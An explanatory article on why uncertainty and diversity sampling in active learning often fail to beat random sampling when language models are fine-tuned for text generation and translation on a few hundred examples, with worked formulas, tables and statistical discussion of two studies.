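# Why uncertainty and diversity sampling may not beat random sampling when fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

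## How active learning chooses examples and what it assumes

Active learning is a set of machine learning methods for choosing which examples people should label. A model that sorts documents or translates sentences learns from examples paired with correct answers, which people have to write. Raw text is usually plentiful, but labelling it is expensive. In active learning, a program scores the unlabelled examples, people label only the top-scoring ones, and the model trains on those. Settles (2009) gave the field's central hypothesis in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, which is that a learning algorithm will do better with less training data if it can choose that data itself.

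Most of the scores fall into two families. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples on which the current model is least certain of its output. Diversity sampling picks examples that differ from one another and from those already labelled. Practitioners often combine the two. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus on technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, annotators began with 50 to 100 texts per language chosen for diversity alone, and later batches were chosen for both diversity and uncertainty.

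Researchers first developed both methods for classification tasks like this one. In text generation, such as translation or summarization, the same methods often do no better than random sampling when people can label only a few hundred examples. Writing out the scores and the reasons people trusted them helps show what might go wrong.

### The loop

The procedure starts from a pool, which is a set of unlabelled examples, and an annotation budget, which is the number of examples people can afford to label. An acquisition function gives every example in the pool a score. Each round then runs like this:

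1. Compute the acquisition function for every example in the pool, using the current model.
2. Take the $b$ examples with the highest scores out of the pool and have people label them.
3. Fine-tune the model on the labelled examples, which means training an already pre-trained model further on this one task.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new model, until the budget runs out.

Active learning setups differ between studies. In *Active Learning for Natural Language Generation*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2023) return to the original pre-trained model in every round and fine-tune it on everything labelled so far. They start with no labels, because their model can already attempt each task from a written instruction. Older systems needed a small random set of labelled examples first, since an untrained model's scores are meaningless. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation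 Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) start with 100 translated sentence pairs. Both groups use pools of 10,000 examples.

The baseline in all this work is random sampling, where researchers draw the same number of examples uniformly from the pool, label them, and train the model in the same way. Random sampling needs no scoring, and the resulting sample tends to resemble the pool.

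In the classical theory of active learning, the program gets one label at a time and updates the model after each. Sener and Savarese (2017) pointed out in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that this does not work for neural networks, because a single example barely changes the model and retraining after every label takes far too long. So people label in batches. But if each example is scored separately, the top-ranked examples can include many near-duplicates that the model is uncertain about for the same reason, and labeling the second copy helps much less than labeling the first.

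In most published experiments, researchers only simulate the loop by taking a dataset that already has answers and hiding each answer until the program selects that example. This makes comparisons inexpensive, but it treats every label as equally costly and reliable. Perlitz and colleagues note that the selected examples may be harder for people to annotate, or may lead different annotators to write very different outputs, and a simulation can't show either problem.

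Budgets of 100 to 500 examples can be realistic for translation because professional translators are expensive. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus*, estimated that professionally translating 136,656 words of English Wikipedia text into French would cost around €50,000, before any allowance for the technical vocabulary. The text has 6,193 segments, so this comes to about €8 a segment, or some €800 for 100 segments and €4,000 for 500. French is an easy case, with plenty of translators and good machine translation to start from. Marmonier and colleagues judged the full sum too high, so they corrected machine output instead and kept the money for regional languages of France such as Occitan and Picard. For languages like these, a few hundred expertly translated sentences could easily be the whole budget, and the choice of sentences would matter a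 good deal.

### Scores for uncertainty

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the formulas here, which follow Flores and colleagues, $x$ is the input, $\hat y$ is the model's output, $|\hat y|$ is the number of tokens in that output, and $\hat y_t$ is its $t$-th token.

Mean token probability is the simplest:

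$$f_{\text{prob}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}p(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t},x)$$

This method averages the probabilities of the tokens in the output and sends the examples with the lowest average to the annotators. It ignores how the remaining probability is distributed, so a token with probability 0.5 counts the same whether one other token has the other 0.5 or a thousand tokens share it.

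Mean token entropy does take the rivals into account. With $V$ for the vocabulary and $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at step $t$,

$$f_{\text{ent}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}H_t,\qquad H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The entropy $H_t$ is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Annotators label the examples with the highest average entropy.

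For example, suppose a model translates "She left." into German as "Sie ging." in three tokens, and only a few tokens have non-negligible probability.

- At the first step "Sie" has probability 0.9 and "Die" has 0.1. With natural logarithms the entropy is $-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.325$.
- At the second step "ging" has 0.5, "ist" has 0.25 (the start of "ist gegangen") and "fuhr" has 0.25. The entropy is $0.5\ln 2+2\times 0.25\ln 4\approx 1.040$.
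- At the third step the full stop has probability 1, so the entropy is 0.

The mean token entropy is $(0.325+1.040+0)/3\approx 0.455$, and the mean token probability is $(0.9+0.5+1)/3=0.8$. If the model had put all its probability on "ging" at the second step, the mean entropy would have been about 0.108. A model that spread its probability evenly over 10,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 9.2 at every step. About three quarters of the total entropy in the example comes from the verb, where the model has several possible continuations, all of them acceptable German.

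BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, tries to separate two reasons why a model might spread its probability. One is that the input really does allow several answers. The other is that the model has not yet learned enough to settle on one, and more labels should help only in that case. To tell them apart, the method uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, so that repeated runs behave like slightly different models. In the sequence form that Flores and colleagues use, with $k$ dropout outputs $\hat y^{(1)},\dots,\hat y^{(k)}$ and $H^{(i)}_t$ for the entropy at step $t$ of the $i$-th,

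$$f_{\text{BALD}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{t}H_t-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|\hat y^{(i)}|}\sum_{t}H^{(i)}_t$$

For example, if one dropout model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, their average is an even split, with entropy 0.693. Each model has an entropy of only 0.325. The difference, 0.368, measures how much the two confident models disagree. If both models had given each token 0.5, the average would be the same, but the difference would be zero. The measure is rougher for whole sentences, because the first term comes from the model's ordinary output instead of the average, and the dropout outputs may be different sentences of different lengths.

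The last of the uncertainty scores skips the probabilities and compares finished texts. The model writes $N=10$ outputs for the same input with dropout switched on, and METEOR, an automatic measure of how closely two sentences match in their words, compares every pair:

$$f_{\text{sim}}(x)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\text{METEOR}\big(\hat y^{(i)},\hat y^{(j)}\big)$$

Low similarity counts as high uncertainty. Perlitz and colleagues use a close relative, in which BLEU, another word-overlap measure, takes the place of METEOR.

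### Scores for diversity

The greedy core-set method needs only a distance between examples. For text, a common choice is to run each sentence through the model, average the internal vectors over its tokens, and measure the distance $\Delta$ between the averages. The method then repeatedly adds the pool example that lies farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour:

$$u=\arg\max_{x\in \text{pool}}\ \min_{y\in \text{labelled}}\Delta(x,y)$$

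After each pick, $u$ counts as labelled and the distances change, so a batch cannot fill up with near-duplicates. For example, suppose there are five points in a plane and people have already labelled one of them, A.

| Point | Position | Distance to nearest labelled point | After picking E | After picking D as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | labelled | labelled | labelled |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
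| C | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (4, 1) | 4.12 | 4.12 | labelled |
| E | (0, 6) | 6 | labelled | labelled |

The greedy rule picks E first, though no other point in the pool is near it. Someone who could label only one more point might well prefer D, because C is right beside it. Labelling A and D would put four of the five points within distance 1 of a label, whereas labelling A and E leaves C and D far from any label. But the greedy rule depends only on the point farthest from a label, and labelling D would leave E at distance 6, as before.

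This is less perverse than it looks, because Sener and Savarese derived the rule from a theorem about classifiers. Call $\delta$ the covering radius: the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest labelled point. Suppose the model fits its labelled examples perfectly, and suppose the loss and the class probabilities change only gradually from one point to the next. Then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the average loss over the whole pool is at most

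$$\delta\,(\lambda_{\ell}+\lambda_{\mu}LC)+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

where $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\mu$ limit how fast the loss and the class probabilities can change with distance, $L$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the size of the pool. The number of labels does not appear anywhere. As far as the bound goes, a new label is worth nothing unless it shrinks $\delta$, and in the example only E does. Finding the smallest possible $\delta$ for a given budget is computationally hard, but the greedy rule never ends up with more than twice the optimum.

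Sener and Savarese described robustness to outliers as a weakness of their approach. Their full method may leave up to one point in ten thousand uncovered, which is only one sentence in a pool of 10,000. The greedy version, which both Perlitz and colleagues and Flores and colleagues use, has no such allowance. Sener and Savarese also had a reason to want some unusual points, because a rival method that labelled only cluster centres did poorly in their image experiments, and they thought it was missing the tails of the data. But they were labelling thousands of images. With 100 labels, each odd example takes up 1% of the labels, and text pools contain many odd examples. The Wikipedia text that Marmonier and colleagues translated, for instance, includes the segment "Another early globe, the Hunt–Lenox Globe, ca.", which was cut off by a splitting error.

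DelFy (decay logarithm frequency) measures diversity by counting words. In the version that Flores and colleagues use, a sentence $x$ with words $x_1,\dots,x_{|x|}$ gets

$$\text{DelFy}(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\frac{\log(C(x_i\mid U)+1)}{\sum_{w\in U}\log(C(w\mid U)+1)}\;e^{-\lambda_1 C(x_i\mid L)}\;e^{-\lambda_2 C(x_i\mid \hat U(x))}$$

Here $C(w\mid S)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in a set of sentences $S$ (a different $C$ from the number of classes above), $U$ is the pool, and $L$ is the set already selected. The set $\hat U(x)$ holds the pool sentences that ranked above $x$ in a preliminary pass, which used the same formula without the last factor. The last factor stops a batch from collecting the same words repeatedly.

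The preference for rare words that people usually attribute to DelFy comes entirely from its penalties, because the fraction in its formula is larger for common words. Before any penalty, a word that occurs 100 times in the pool contributes $\ln 101\approx 4.62$, and one that occurs twice contributes $\ln 3\approx 1.10$. Once the selected set contains five copies of the common word, with $\lambda_1=1$, that word's contribution is multiplied by $e^{-5}$ and falls to about 0.03. The rare word, if still unseen, then contributes about 35 times as much. Common words therefore lose their value almost immediately, and after that a sentence needs new vocabulary to score well.

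### Two assumptions

None of these formulas mentions the test score, which is what anybody actually wants to improve. Something has to connect the two. Flores and colleagues, who set out to test the connection, state it as two assumptions:

1. Training on a more informative or more diverse set of examples gives a better test score.
2. A model benefits most from training on the examples it currently does badly on.

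The first claim is about whole training sets, and the second is about the individual examples in them. Uncertainty and diversity scores both depend on the second claim. Uncertainty sampling uses it explicitly, while diversity sampling relies on it by assuming that a model will do poorly on inputs unlike its training data, so training on one novel example should improve its performance on all similar examples in the test set.

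According to Perlitz and colleagues, uncertainty sampling relies on two assumptions. The first is that high uncertainty goes with high error, and the second is that labelling high-error examples helps more than labelling others. A strategy could pick out the high-error examples perfectly and still fail if the model learned little from them.

### Why both seemed safe in classification

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows how much selection can reduce the number of labels needed, using points on a line where every point to the left of an unknown threshold belongs to one class and every point to the right belongs to the other. To place the threshold with an error of at most $\epsilon$, a learner that labels random points needs about $1/\epsilon$ labels, or a million when $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. An active learner needs about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$, or 20 for the same error, because it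 can repeatedly ask for the label of the middle remaining point and discard the half whose labels this settles.

The classes of points near the threshold are still undetermined, and the current classifier makes its mistakes there. Labeling a point far from the threshold only confirms what the other labels already implied. So in this setting, the most uncertain examples are also the ones the classifier is most likely to get wrong and the most useful to label, and both assumptions hold for uncertainty sampling.

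Settles gives a two-dimensional version with 400 points in two round clouds. A classifier trained on 30 random labels got 70 percent of the remaining points right, and one trained on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty got 90 percent. With clouds that far apart, the best straight line would be right nearly 98 percent of the time, so the random draw looks unlucky, and the example is better as an illustration than as evidence. His other example uses real text, 2,000 Usenet posts about baseball or hockey. Averaged over ten splits of the data, accuracy after 30 labels was 81 percent with uncertainty sampling and 73 percent with random sampling.

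Diversity sampling is appealing because of a similar idealised case. If the pool falls into five neat clusters and each cluster contains only one class, five labels are enough, one per cluster. Dasgupta calls this hopelessly optimistic for real data.

Active learning can also fail in classification. Dasgupta describes data in four groups on a line, with 45 percent of the points in each of the two outer groups and 5 percent in each of the two inner ones. A small random starting sample will probably come only from the outer groups. The learner then places its threshold inside one of the inner groups and queries only the points nearest that threshold, so it never gets a label from the other inner group. Its error settles at 5 percent, when 2.5 percent was possible, however many more labels it gets. Dasgupta calls this sampling bias and regards it as the most fundamental challenge in active learning.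 Random sampling would eventually have found the neglected group. In Sener and Savarese's image experiments, where labels came in large batches, random sampling beat the uncertainty methods. They attribute this to batches full of related images.

### What changes when the output is text

In classification, an example normally has one right label, so a model that splits its probability between two labels is giving at least one of them too much. Perlitz and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't hold for generation. Most inputs have several legitimate outputs, and a model that spreads its probability over them may be working well. The entropy for "She left." above came mostly from a choice between "ging", "ist gegangen" and "fuhr", and a human translator labeling it would pick one of the three and teach the model very little. For a paraphrasing system, producing varied outputs is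 even part of the goal. Translation ties the output more closely to the input, but it still leaves choices of word order, tense and vocabulary at nearly every step.

BALD was designed to ignore this kind of harmless uncertainty, so in principle it should be less affected, but the rough sentence-level version may not ignore it in practice.

The other big difference is the size of the output space. A classifier chooses among two classes, or perhaps a few hundred, while a language model chooses among roughly 10,000 tokens or more at every step, so an output of only ten tokens has about $10^{40}$ possible forms. There is no single boundary to find by repeated halving, and the argument that 20 labels can replace a million has no obvious counterpart. Some classification strategies also become impossible to run. One of them estimates how much each possible label would change the model and averages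 over the labels, which is feasible for ten classes but not for $10^{40}$ sentences.

Sener and Savarese's guarantee also loosens as the number of classes $C$ grows, which they used to explain why core-set selection helped less on a dataset with 100 image classes than on one with 10. For next-token prediction, with the vocabulary as the set of classes, the bound would probably be too loose to help choose which sentences to translate.

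Results are also harder to measure for translation than for classification, because a translation needs a graded score rather than a mark of right or wrong. Flores and colleagues use ChrF+, a variant of ChrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares the character sequences in the output with those in a human reference translation. They describe it as a character-level F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output). If the reference has "ging" and the model writes "gingen", three of the five two-letter sequences in "gingen" occur in "ging", so precision is 3/5. All three sequences in "ging" occur in "gingen", so recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.75. A measure that counted only whole matching words would give zero. The full score combines sequences of several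 lengths across the sentence.

Flores and colleagues chose ChrF because it does not depend on tokenization and because it penalizes the inflections and spelling variants common in low-resource languages less than word-level scores do. But ChrF compares the output with a single reference. If the reference reads "Sie ging." and the model writes "Sie ist gegangen.", the model loses points for a correct translation. So researchers who use ChrF to find the sentences a model translates badly will also select some that it translates correctly but differently from the reference.

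## Nine text generation datasets: selection against random choice

Before 2023, papers on active learning for text generation typically reported success on one task and dataset. Perlitz and colleagues then compared four selection strategies with random sampling on nine datasets and found that none was clearly better across all of them. They also examined what the strategies had selected, which is more useful than the scores for understanding why selection failed.

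### The experiment

The nine datasets covered four tasks. In paraphrasing, the model rewords a sentence. In summarization, it shortens a Reddit post or a piece of evidence from a debating competition. In question generation, it gets a passage and an answer and writes a question that leads to that answer. In formality transfer, it rewrites an informal sentence in a formal style. The study left out translation, which Flores and colleagues tested later.

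The model was FLAN-T5 Large, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. It has about 780 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Two of the four strategies, mean token entropy and MC dropout, measured uncertainty. MC dropout compares several outputs generated for the same input with dropout turned on. The other two strategies were greedy core-set selection and IDDS, which favours examples that resemble the unlabelled pool but not the examples already labelled.

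Each experiment started with no labeled examples, added 20 in the first round, and reached 1,000 after 18 rounds. Nine datasets, five selection methods (including random sampling), 18 rounds and five repetitions make 4,050 training runs.

Core-set selection needs at least one labelled example to measure distances from, so Perlitz and colleagues drew one example at random and chose the other 19 with the greedy rule.

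### How often selection won

Four strategies on nine datasets give 36 comparisons with random sampling. If every strategy were exactly as good as random, and the comparisons were independent, a test at the 5 percent level would still produce about two false wins on average, and 84 percent of such studies would have at least one. This is one way that a literature of single-dataset papers could overstate the benefit of selection strategies.

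To guard against this, Perlitz and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a correction for the number of comparisons. The test ranks the differences between paired scores by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For example, suppose a strategy's lead over random sampling in five repetitions is +0.8, −0.1, +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 points. The positive differences have ranks 5, 4 and 3, which add up to 12 out of a possible 15. If each sign were a coin flip, a total of 12 or more would occur 5 times in 32, so this lead could easily be luck.

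If a strategy is no better than random choice, it still has a 1/32 probability, or about 0.031, of beating it in all five repetitions. Correcting for just the four strategies lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, so five repetitions at a single budget can never reach it. A significant result therefore also needs scores from other rounds. Those scores are not independent, because each round's labelled set contains all the earlier ones, and treating them as independent makes wins look more certain than they are. This is a minor concern here because the study did not find many wins.

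Core-set selection and MC dropout each beat random sampling on at most one of the nine datasets. No strategy had a clear advantage in paraphrasing or formality transfer. In summarization and question generation, some strategies beat random sampling, but only on some datasets.

The learning curves also levelled off early. A good part of the improvement over the original model came with the first 20 labels, although Perlitz and colleagues do not give a percentage. This makes any advantage from selection hard to see. Suppose a model scores 30 before fine-tuning, 35 after 20 labels and 37 after 1,000. Everything labelled after the first round then adds only two points, and an advantage worth a quarter of that gain would be half a point, which training noise could hide. On such a flat curve, gaining half a point might still take hundreds of labels, so a small difference in score doesn't prove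 that the choice of strategy has little effect on labelling costs.

### From "largely ineffective" to "inconsistent"

The first version of the paper, from May 2023, called existing strategies "largely ineffective" for text generation. The October revision, which Perlitz and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference that December, calls their performance "inconsistent" because they beat random sampling in some cases but not in others.

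The rest of the published paper is more negative than its abstract. According to the discussion, no strategy was systematically and clearly superior to random sampling, and the gains in earlier papers were not robust. Flores and colleagues summarize the study even more bluntly, saying that the strategies did not outperform random sampling with 100 to 500 examples.

"Inconsistent" is the more accurate word. But the distinction may not matter much to someone with a new dataset and money for 300 labels, who has to pick a strategy before finding out whether it works on that dataset. Comparing several strategies would mean paying for several sets of labels.

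### Were the selected examples redundant or odd?

Two familiar explanations for a failed strategy are that its batches contain too many similar examples, and that they contain too many outliers. Perlitz and colleagues measured both, using the vectors that the model's encoder (the part that processes the input) produces for each example. Write $z_x$ for the vector of example $x$, $\bar z_B$ for the average vector of a batch $B$, and $N_{10}(x)$ for the ten pool examples closest to $x$. The two measures are then

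$$\text{diversity}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\lVert z_x-\bar z_B\rVert$$

$$\text{outlier score}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{y\in N_{10}(x)}\lVert z_x-z_y\rVert$$

Diversity is the average distance from the examples in a batch to the batch's centre. The outlier score is the average distance from those examples to their neighbours in the pool, so it is high when the batch comes from sparse regions.

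The five points from the earlier greedy rule example, A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (4, 0), D (4, 1) and E (0, 6), also illustrate how these measures behave. Because there are so few points, the outlier score here uses one neighbour instead of ten.

| Batch | Diversity | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and D | 2.06 | 1 |
| A and E | 3 | 3.5 |

Starting from A, the greedy rule picks E, which gives the highest value in both columns. In the real batches, core-set selection likewise had the highest diversity and the highest outlier score of all the strategies.

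Core-set selection produced diverse batches, as designed, but they rarely led to better models, so a lack of diversity does not explain the poor results. Outliers could still explain them. Because the batches were diverse but also contained outliers, we cannot tell from these measurements whether diverse batches without outliers would have done better.

The uncertainty strategies were close to random sampling on both measures. This is evidence against the idea that they chose redundant examples, which was Sener and Savarese's explanation for the failures on images, or that they chose outliers, which people often suspect uncertainty sampling of doing.

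The diversity measure can miss near-copies. A batch of ten near-copies of A and ten of E would have a diversity of about 3, despite containing only two distinct examples. But near-copies in a batch are also close neighbours in the pool, so a batch full of them should have an unusually low outlier score, and the uncertainty batches did not. Neither measure can detect anything odd about the reference outputs, since both depend only on the inputs.

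### Were the uncertain examples the ones with poor outputs?

After mostly ruling out redundancy and outliers, Perlitz and colleagues examined the two assumptions behind uncertainty sampling. The first is that high uncertainty goes with high error. To test it, they scored the model's outputs against the references and calculated the percentage change from the whole pool's average score to each selected batch's average. For example, if the pool averaged 40 and a batch averaged 34, the change would be −15 percent.

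Averaged over the datasets, the model scored lower on the batches chosen by uncertainty than on those chosen by the other strategies. This supports, to some extent, the assumption that uncertainty sampling picks examples the model does poorly on.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad output, however. When an input has many good outputs, the model's entropy tends to be higher and its score against a single reference tends to be lower, so uncertain inputs could score low even where the outputs were good. The study's averages can't separate these cases from real errors.

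### The Oracle

Perlitz and colleagues tested the second assumption, that high-error examples are the most useful to label, with a strategy they call Oracle, which uses the true evaluation scores to pick the lowest-scoring examples. Oracle is impractical outside an experiment because it needs a reference output for every example in the pool before any are selected for labeling. It is very useful as a test, though, because if poor outputs mark the most valuable examples, Oracle should improve the model faster than any other strategy, especially since the study used the same metric to judge the final model.

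It brought some gains over random sampling in paraphrasing. On the other tasks it generally did very poorly.

This is stronger evidence against uncertainty sampling than the failure of any particular uncertainty score. When mean token entropy does no better than random, a defender of the approach can always say that entropy is a crude way to find errors and that a better score would succeed. A rough calculation shows why the Oracle closes off this reply. Let $s$ be an uncertainty score, $e$ the model's error on an example and $u$ how useful the example would be for training. If $s$ is related to $u$ only through $e$, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply:

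$$\rho(s,u)=\rho(s,e)\,\rho(e,u)$$

If the correlations on the right-hand side are 0.4 and 0.5, the score's correlation with usefulness is only 0.2, which could easily be lost in the noise. A better uncertainty score would raise $\rho(s,e)$, which is already 1 for the Oracle. If the Oracle still loses to random sampling, the problem must be $\rho(e,u)$, which measuring uncertainty better cannot change. If $\rho(e,u)$ is negative, a more accurate uncertainty score would make the training set worse.

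This argument could fail in two ways. First, an uncertainty score might predict usefulness through something other than error. BALD is meant to do this, but the study did not include it. Second, the relationship between error and usefulness might not be linear. In its first round, the Oracle takes the worst 20 of 10,000 examples, which could be useless even if moderately bad ones are worth labelling. Ordinary uncertainty scores are less accurate, so they select a less extreme mixture. The result is therefore strong evidence against picking the very worst outputs, but weaker evidence against a mild preference for difficult examples.

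The worst examples may teach so little because of their reference outputs. Their inputs looked ordinary, since the Oracle's batches were about as diverse as random ones and contained about as many outliers. The lowest score in a pool often goes to an example whose reference is unusual, badly written or wrong, and a batch of such examples would train the model to imitate unusual references. This is only a guess, and it fits paraphrasing, the exception, badly, because a sentence has many good paraphrases and one would expect the same trouble there. One difference may be that a model's worst paraphrases are often near-copies of the input. Standard metrics such as iBLEU penalize these, and training on their references would teach the model to reword more, as the task requires.

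The Oracle's results also make the practical strategies' scattered wins harder to explain, because they suggest that the wins didn't come from finding the model's errors. Those wins were in summarization and question generation, where picking the worst outputs worked badly. In paraphrasing, where it worked somewhat, no practical strategy had a clear advantage.

The Oracle did much worse than random sampling, which shows that the choice of examples can matter a good deal, even though the learning curves are flat after 20 labels. In these experiments, sets worse than a random one were easier to find than better ones.

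An older experiment also suggests that there may be little room to improve on random sampling. *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations* (2019) tests an oracle that picks whichever examples most improve the model's performance on data like the test set. This oracle measures usefulness directly, whereas the Oracle of Perlitz and colleagues measures only error. On span detection, a task in which a model marks stretches of a sentence, the 2019 oracle did not substantially improve on random sampling. Adding examples in sets of 5 or 20 gave roughly the same performance as adding them one at a time. The paper raises the possibility that no active learning policy would have beaten random sampling. If a method that can check the benefit of each choice gains so little, an entropy score seems unlikely to gain much. This is only weak evidence about text generation in 2023,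 because the models and tasks were different and an oracle that builds its training set step by step can miss good combinations.

### How far the results reach

Perlitz and colleagues think the failures have several causes, including the loose connection between uncertainty and error, the enormous number of possible outputs, and how unevenly those outputs occur. They note that active learning also struggles with multi-label classification, in which one text can have many labels at once and which has similar properties. If they are right, part of the difficulty comes from the size and imbalance of the output space and has little to do with generation itself.

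The study used one model, and the Oracle's choices depend on that model's mistakes. FLAN-T5 Large had already been trained on a large collection of instruction tasks, which may be why it performed so well with 20 examples. A model with less relevant training might have gained more from careful selection. A larger model would make different mistakes. It would get more of the ordinary examples right, so faulty references might account for a larger share of its lowest scores.

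All the runs also used the same hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. This is a fair way to compare strategies, but the settings may not suit them all equally. A batch of difficult or unusual examples might need more passes through the data, or a lower learning rate, than a random batch of the same size. The experiment shows that selected examples rarely help when everything else stays the same. Some strategies might still have done better with settings tuned for them, but tuning also needs labelled data, and with only 100 labels, few can be set aside for it.

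The experiments used automatic metrics both to select the Oracle's examples and to evaluate every trained model. If a strategy led a model to write better summaries that shared fewer words with the references, the strategy would score worse. Human judges could have caught this, but paying them to rate the outputs of thousands of trained models would have cost far more than active learning is supposed to save on labels.

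## Translation with 100 and 500 sentences: do uncertainty and diversity predict the score?

In April 2026, Flores and colleagues followed the nine-dataset study with two experiments on translation. The first compared selection strategies with random sampling. The second tested an assumption behind the strategies, that a more informative or more diverse training set gives a better test score. They trained models on 100 random sets of sentences and checked whether the sets with higher uncertainty or diversity produced models that translated better. Both experiments went against active learning, though the second is weaker evidence than it seems.

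### Six strategies against random sampling

The experiment used three models: Flan-T5 Base, a smaller version of the model in the previous study; Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters; and Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion. All three date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Each was fine-tuned to translate from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino, giving nine combinations of model and language. For each combination, the six strategies were mean token probability, mean token entropy, BALD, lexical similarity, greedy core-set selection and DelFy. Each strategy was run three times per combination, with different random seeds.

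The pool's sentence pairs came from the training data of Meta's No Language Left Behind project, and the 253 test sentences came from FLORES Plus, a translation benchmark. Training stopped once the score on another 100 held-out translated pairs fell. The budget doesn't include these pairs, although translating them would cost as much as translating the 100 sentences selected at the smaller budget.

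The table gives average ChrF scores for random sampling and for the best and worst strategy in each setting. It leaves out lexical similarity with Llama 3.1 on Filipino, a failed run that scored zero at both budgets.

| Setting | Random, 100 | Best, 100 | Worst, 100 | Random, 500 | Best, 500 | Worst, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Afrikaans | 7.28 | 8.38 (similarity) | 3.47 (DelFy) | 28.38 | 29.58 (BALD) | 11.15 (similarity) |
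| Flan-T5, German | 42.46 | 43.18 (core-set) | 41.14 (similarity) | 43.67 | 44.39 (core-set) | 43.12 (entropy) |
| Flan-T5, Filipino | 31.2 | 27.3 (DelFy) | 18.7 (entropy) | 31.25 | 32.14 (probability) | 28.05 (similarity) |
| Llama 3.1, Afrikaans | 67.74 | 68.51 (core-set) | 66.95 (probability) | 68.41 | 68.91 (BALD) | 64.95 (entropy) |
| Llama 3.1, German | 74.56 | 74.90 (DelFy) | 74.18 (BALD) | 74.17 | 74.56 (core-set) | 73.52 (probability) |
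| Llama 3.1, Filipino | 63.70 | 64.52 (BALD) | 63.21 (entropy) | 64.59 | 63.93 (DelFy) | 62.97 (entropy) |
| Gemma 2, Afrikaans | 58.05 | 60.04 (BALD) | 57.01 (similarity) | 59.09 | 60.36 (entropy) | 55.20 (similarity) |
| Gemma 2, German | 68.20 | 68.58 (BALD) | 67.83 (probability) | 68.27 | 68.49 (DelFy) | 68.02 (similarity) |
| Gemma 2, Filipino | 58.32 | 59.38 (probability) | 58.05 (similarity) | 58.37 | 60.67 (probability) | 57.13 (similarity) |

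At 100 sentences, Flores and colleagues found that selection beat random sampling by a statistically significant margin in 7 of 54 comparisons, with a largest lead of 1.99 points. Selection had the higher average score, significant or not, in 27 of the 54 comparisons at 100 sentences and in 22 at 500.

The losses could be much larger than the wins. With Flan-T5 on Filipino, random sampling scored 31.2 from 100 sentences, and all six strategies scored 3.9 to 12.5 points lower. BALD averaged 19.8 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.3. At least one of those runs must have scored below 14 and at least one above 26, so some scored far below random sampling while others came fairly close to it. Entropy was consistently bad, averaging 18.7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 500 sentences, the worst losses were for Flan-T5 on Afrikaans, where core-set selection scored 14 points below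 random sampling and lexical similarity 17 points below.

The best strategy beats random sampling in eight of the nine settings at both 100 and 500 sentences, which is about what chance would give. If all seven methods were equally good, random sampling would come first in about one setting in seven, so the best of the other six would beat it in 7.7 of the nine settings on average. Knowing the best strategy at one budget also doesn't help much in predicting the best at the other. It stays the same in only two settings, and with Flan-T5 on Afrikaans, lexical similarity has the highest score at 100 sentences and the lowest at 500.

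The two columns for random sampling also show that better selection had little room to raise most scores. In eight of the nine settings, going from 100 random sentences to 500 changed the score by 1.2 points or less, and with Llama 3.1 on German the score fell slightly. If five times as many sentences barely help, a better choice of 100 sentences is unlikely to help much either. The exception is Flan-T5 on Afrikaans, which rose from 7 to 28. A good selection strategy could have made a large difference there, but five of the six strategies scored below random sampling at 500 sentences.

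### What a win means with three runs

Flores and colleagues used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to decide which leads were significant. The test puts the scores of both methods in a single ranking and asks how often chance would place one method's scores so high. With three selected runs and three random runs, there are

$$\binom{6}{3}=20$$

ways to assign three of the six places in the ranking to the selected runs. If selection makes no difference, all 20 are equally likely. In only one of them do the selected runs take the top three places, so a clean sweep has a p-value of 1/20, or exactly 0.05. If a single random run beats a single selected run, the p-value is already 2/20, or 0.10. A strategy therefore passes at the 0.05 level only when its worst run beats the best random run.

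The two-sided test could not have passed, because its smallest possible p-value here is 0.10. *How the Mann-Whitney test works*, a guide from the statistics software company GraphPad, states that the p-value is never below 0.05 with seven or fewer values in total.

With a 1 in 20 chance of a false win in each comparison, 54 comparisons would produce about 2.7 wins on average even if every strategy were no better than random sampling. If the comparisons were independent, seven or more wins would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so the seven observed would be fair evidence that some of the wins are real.

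But the comparisons aren't independent, because all six strategies in a setting are measured against the same three random-sampling runs. If those runs happen to score poorly, several strategies can win at once. Three of the seven wins came from Gemma 2 on Afrikaans, all against the same three runs. Flores and colleagues don't calculate the effect of this sharing, but if we assume that every ranking of the 21 runs in a setting is equally likely, the chance of seven or more wins rises to about 7 percent. The wins are therefore weak evidence of a real benefit somewhere, but they aren't enough to show which strategy or setting it comes from.

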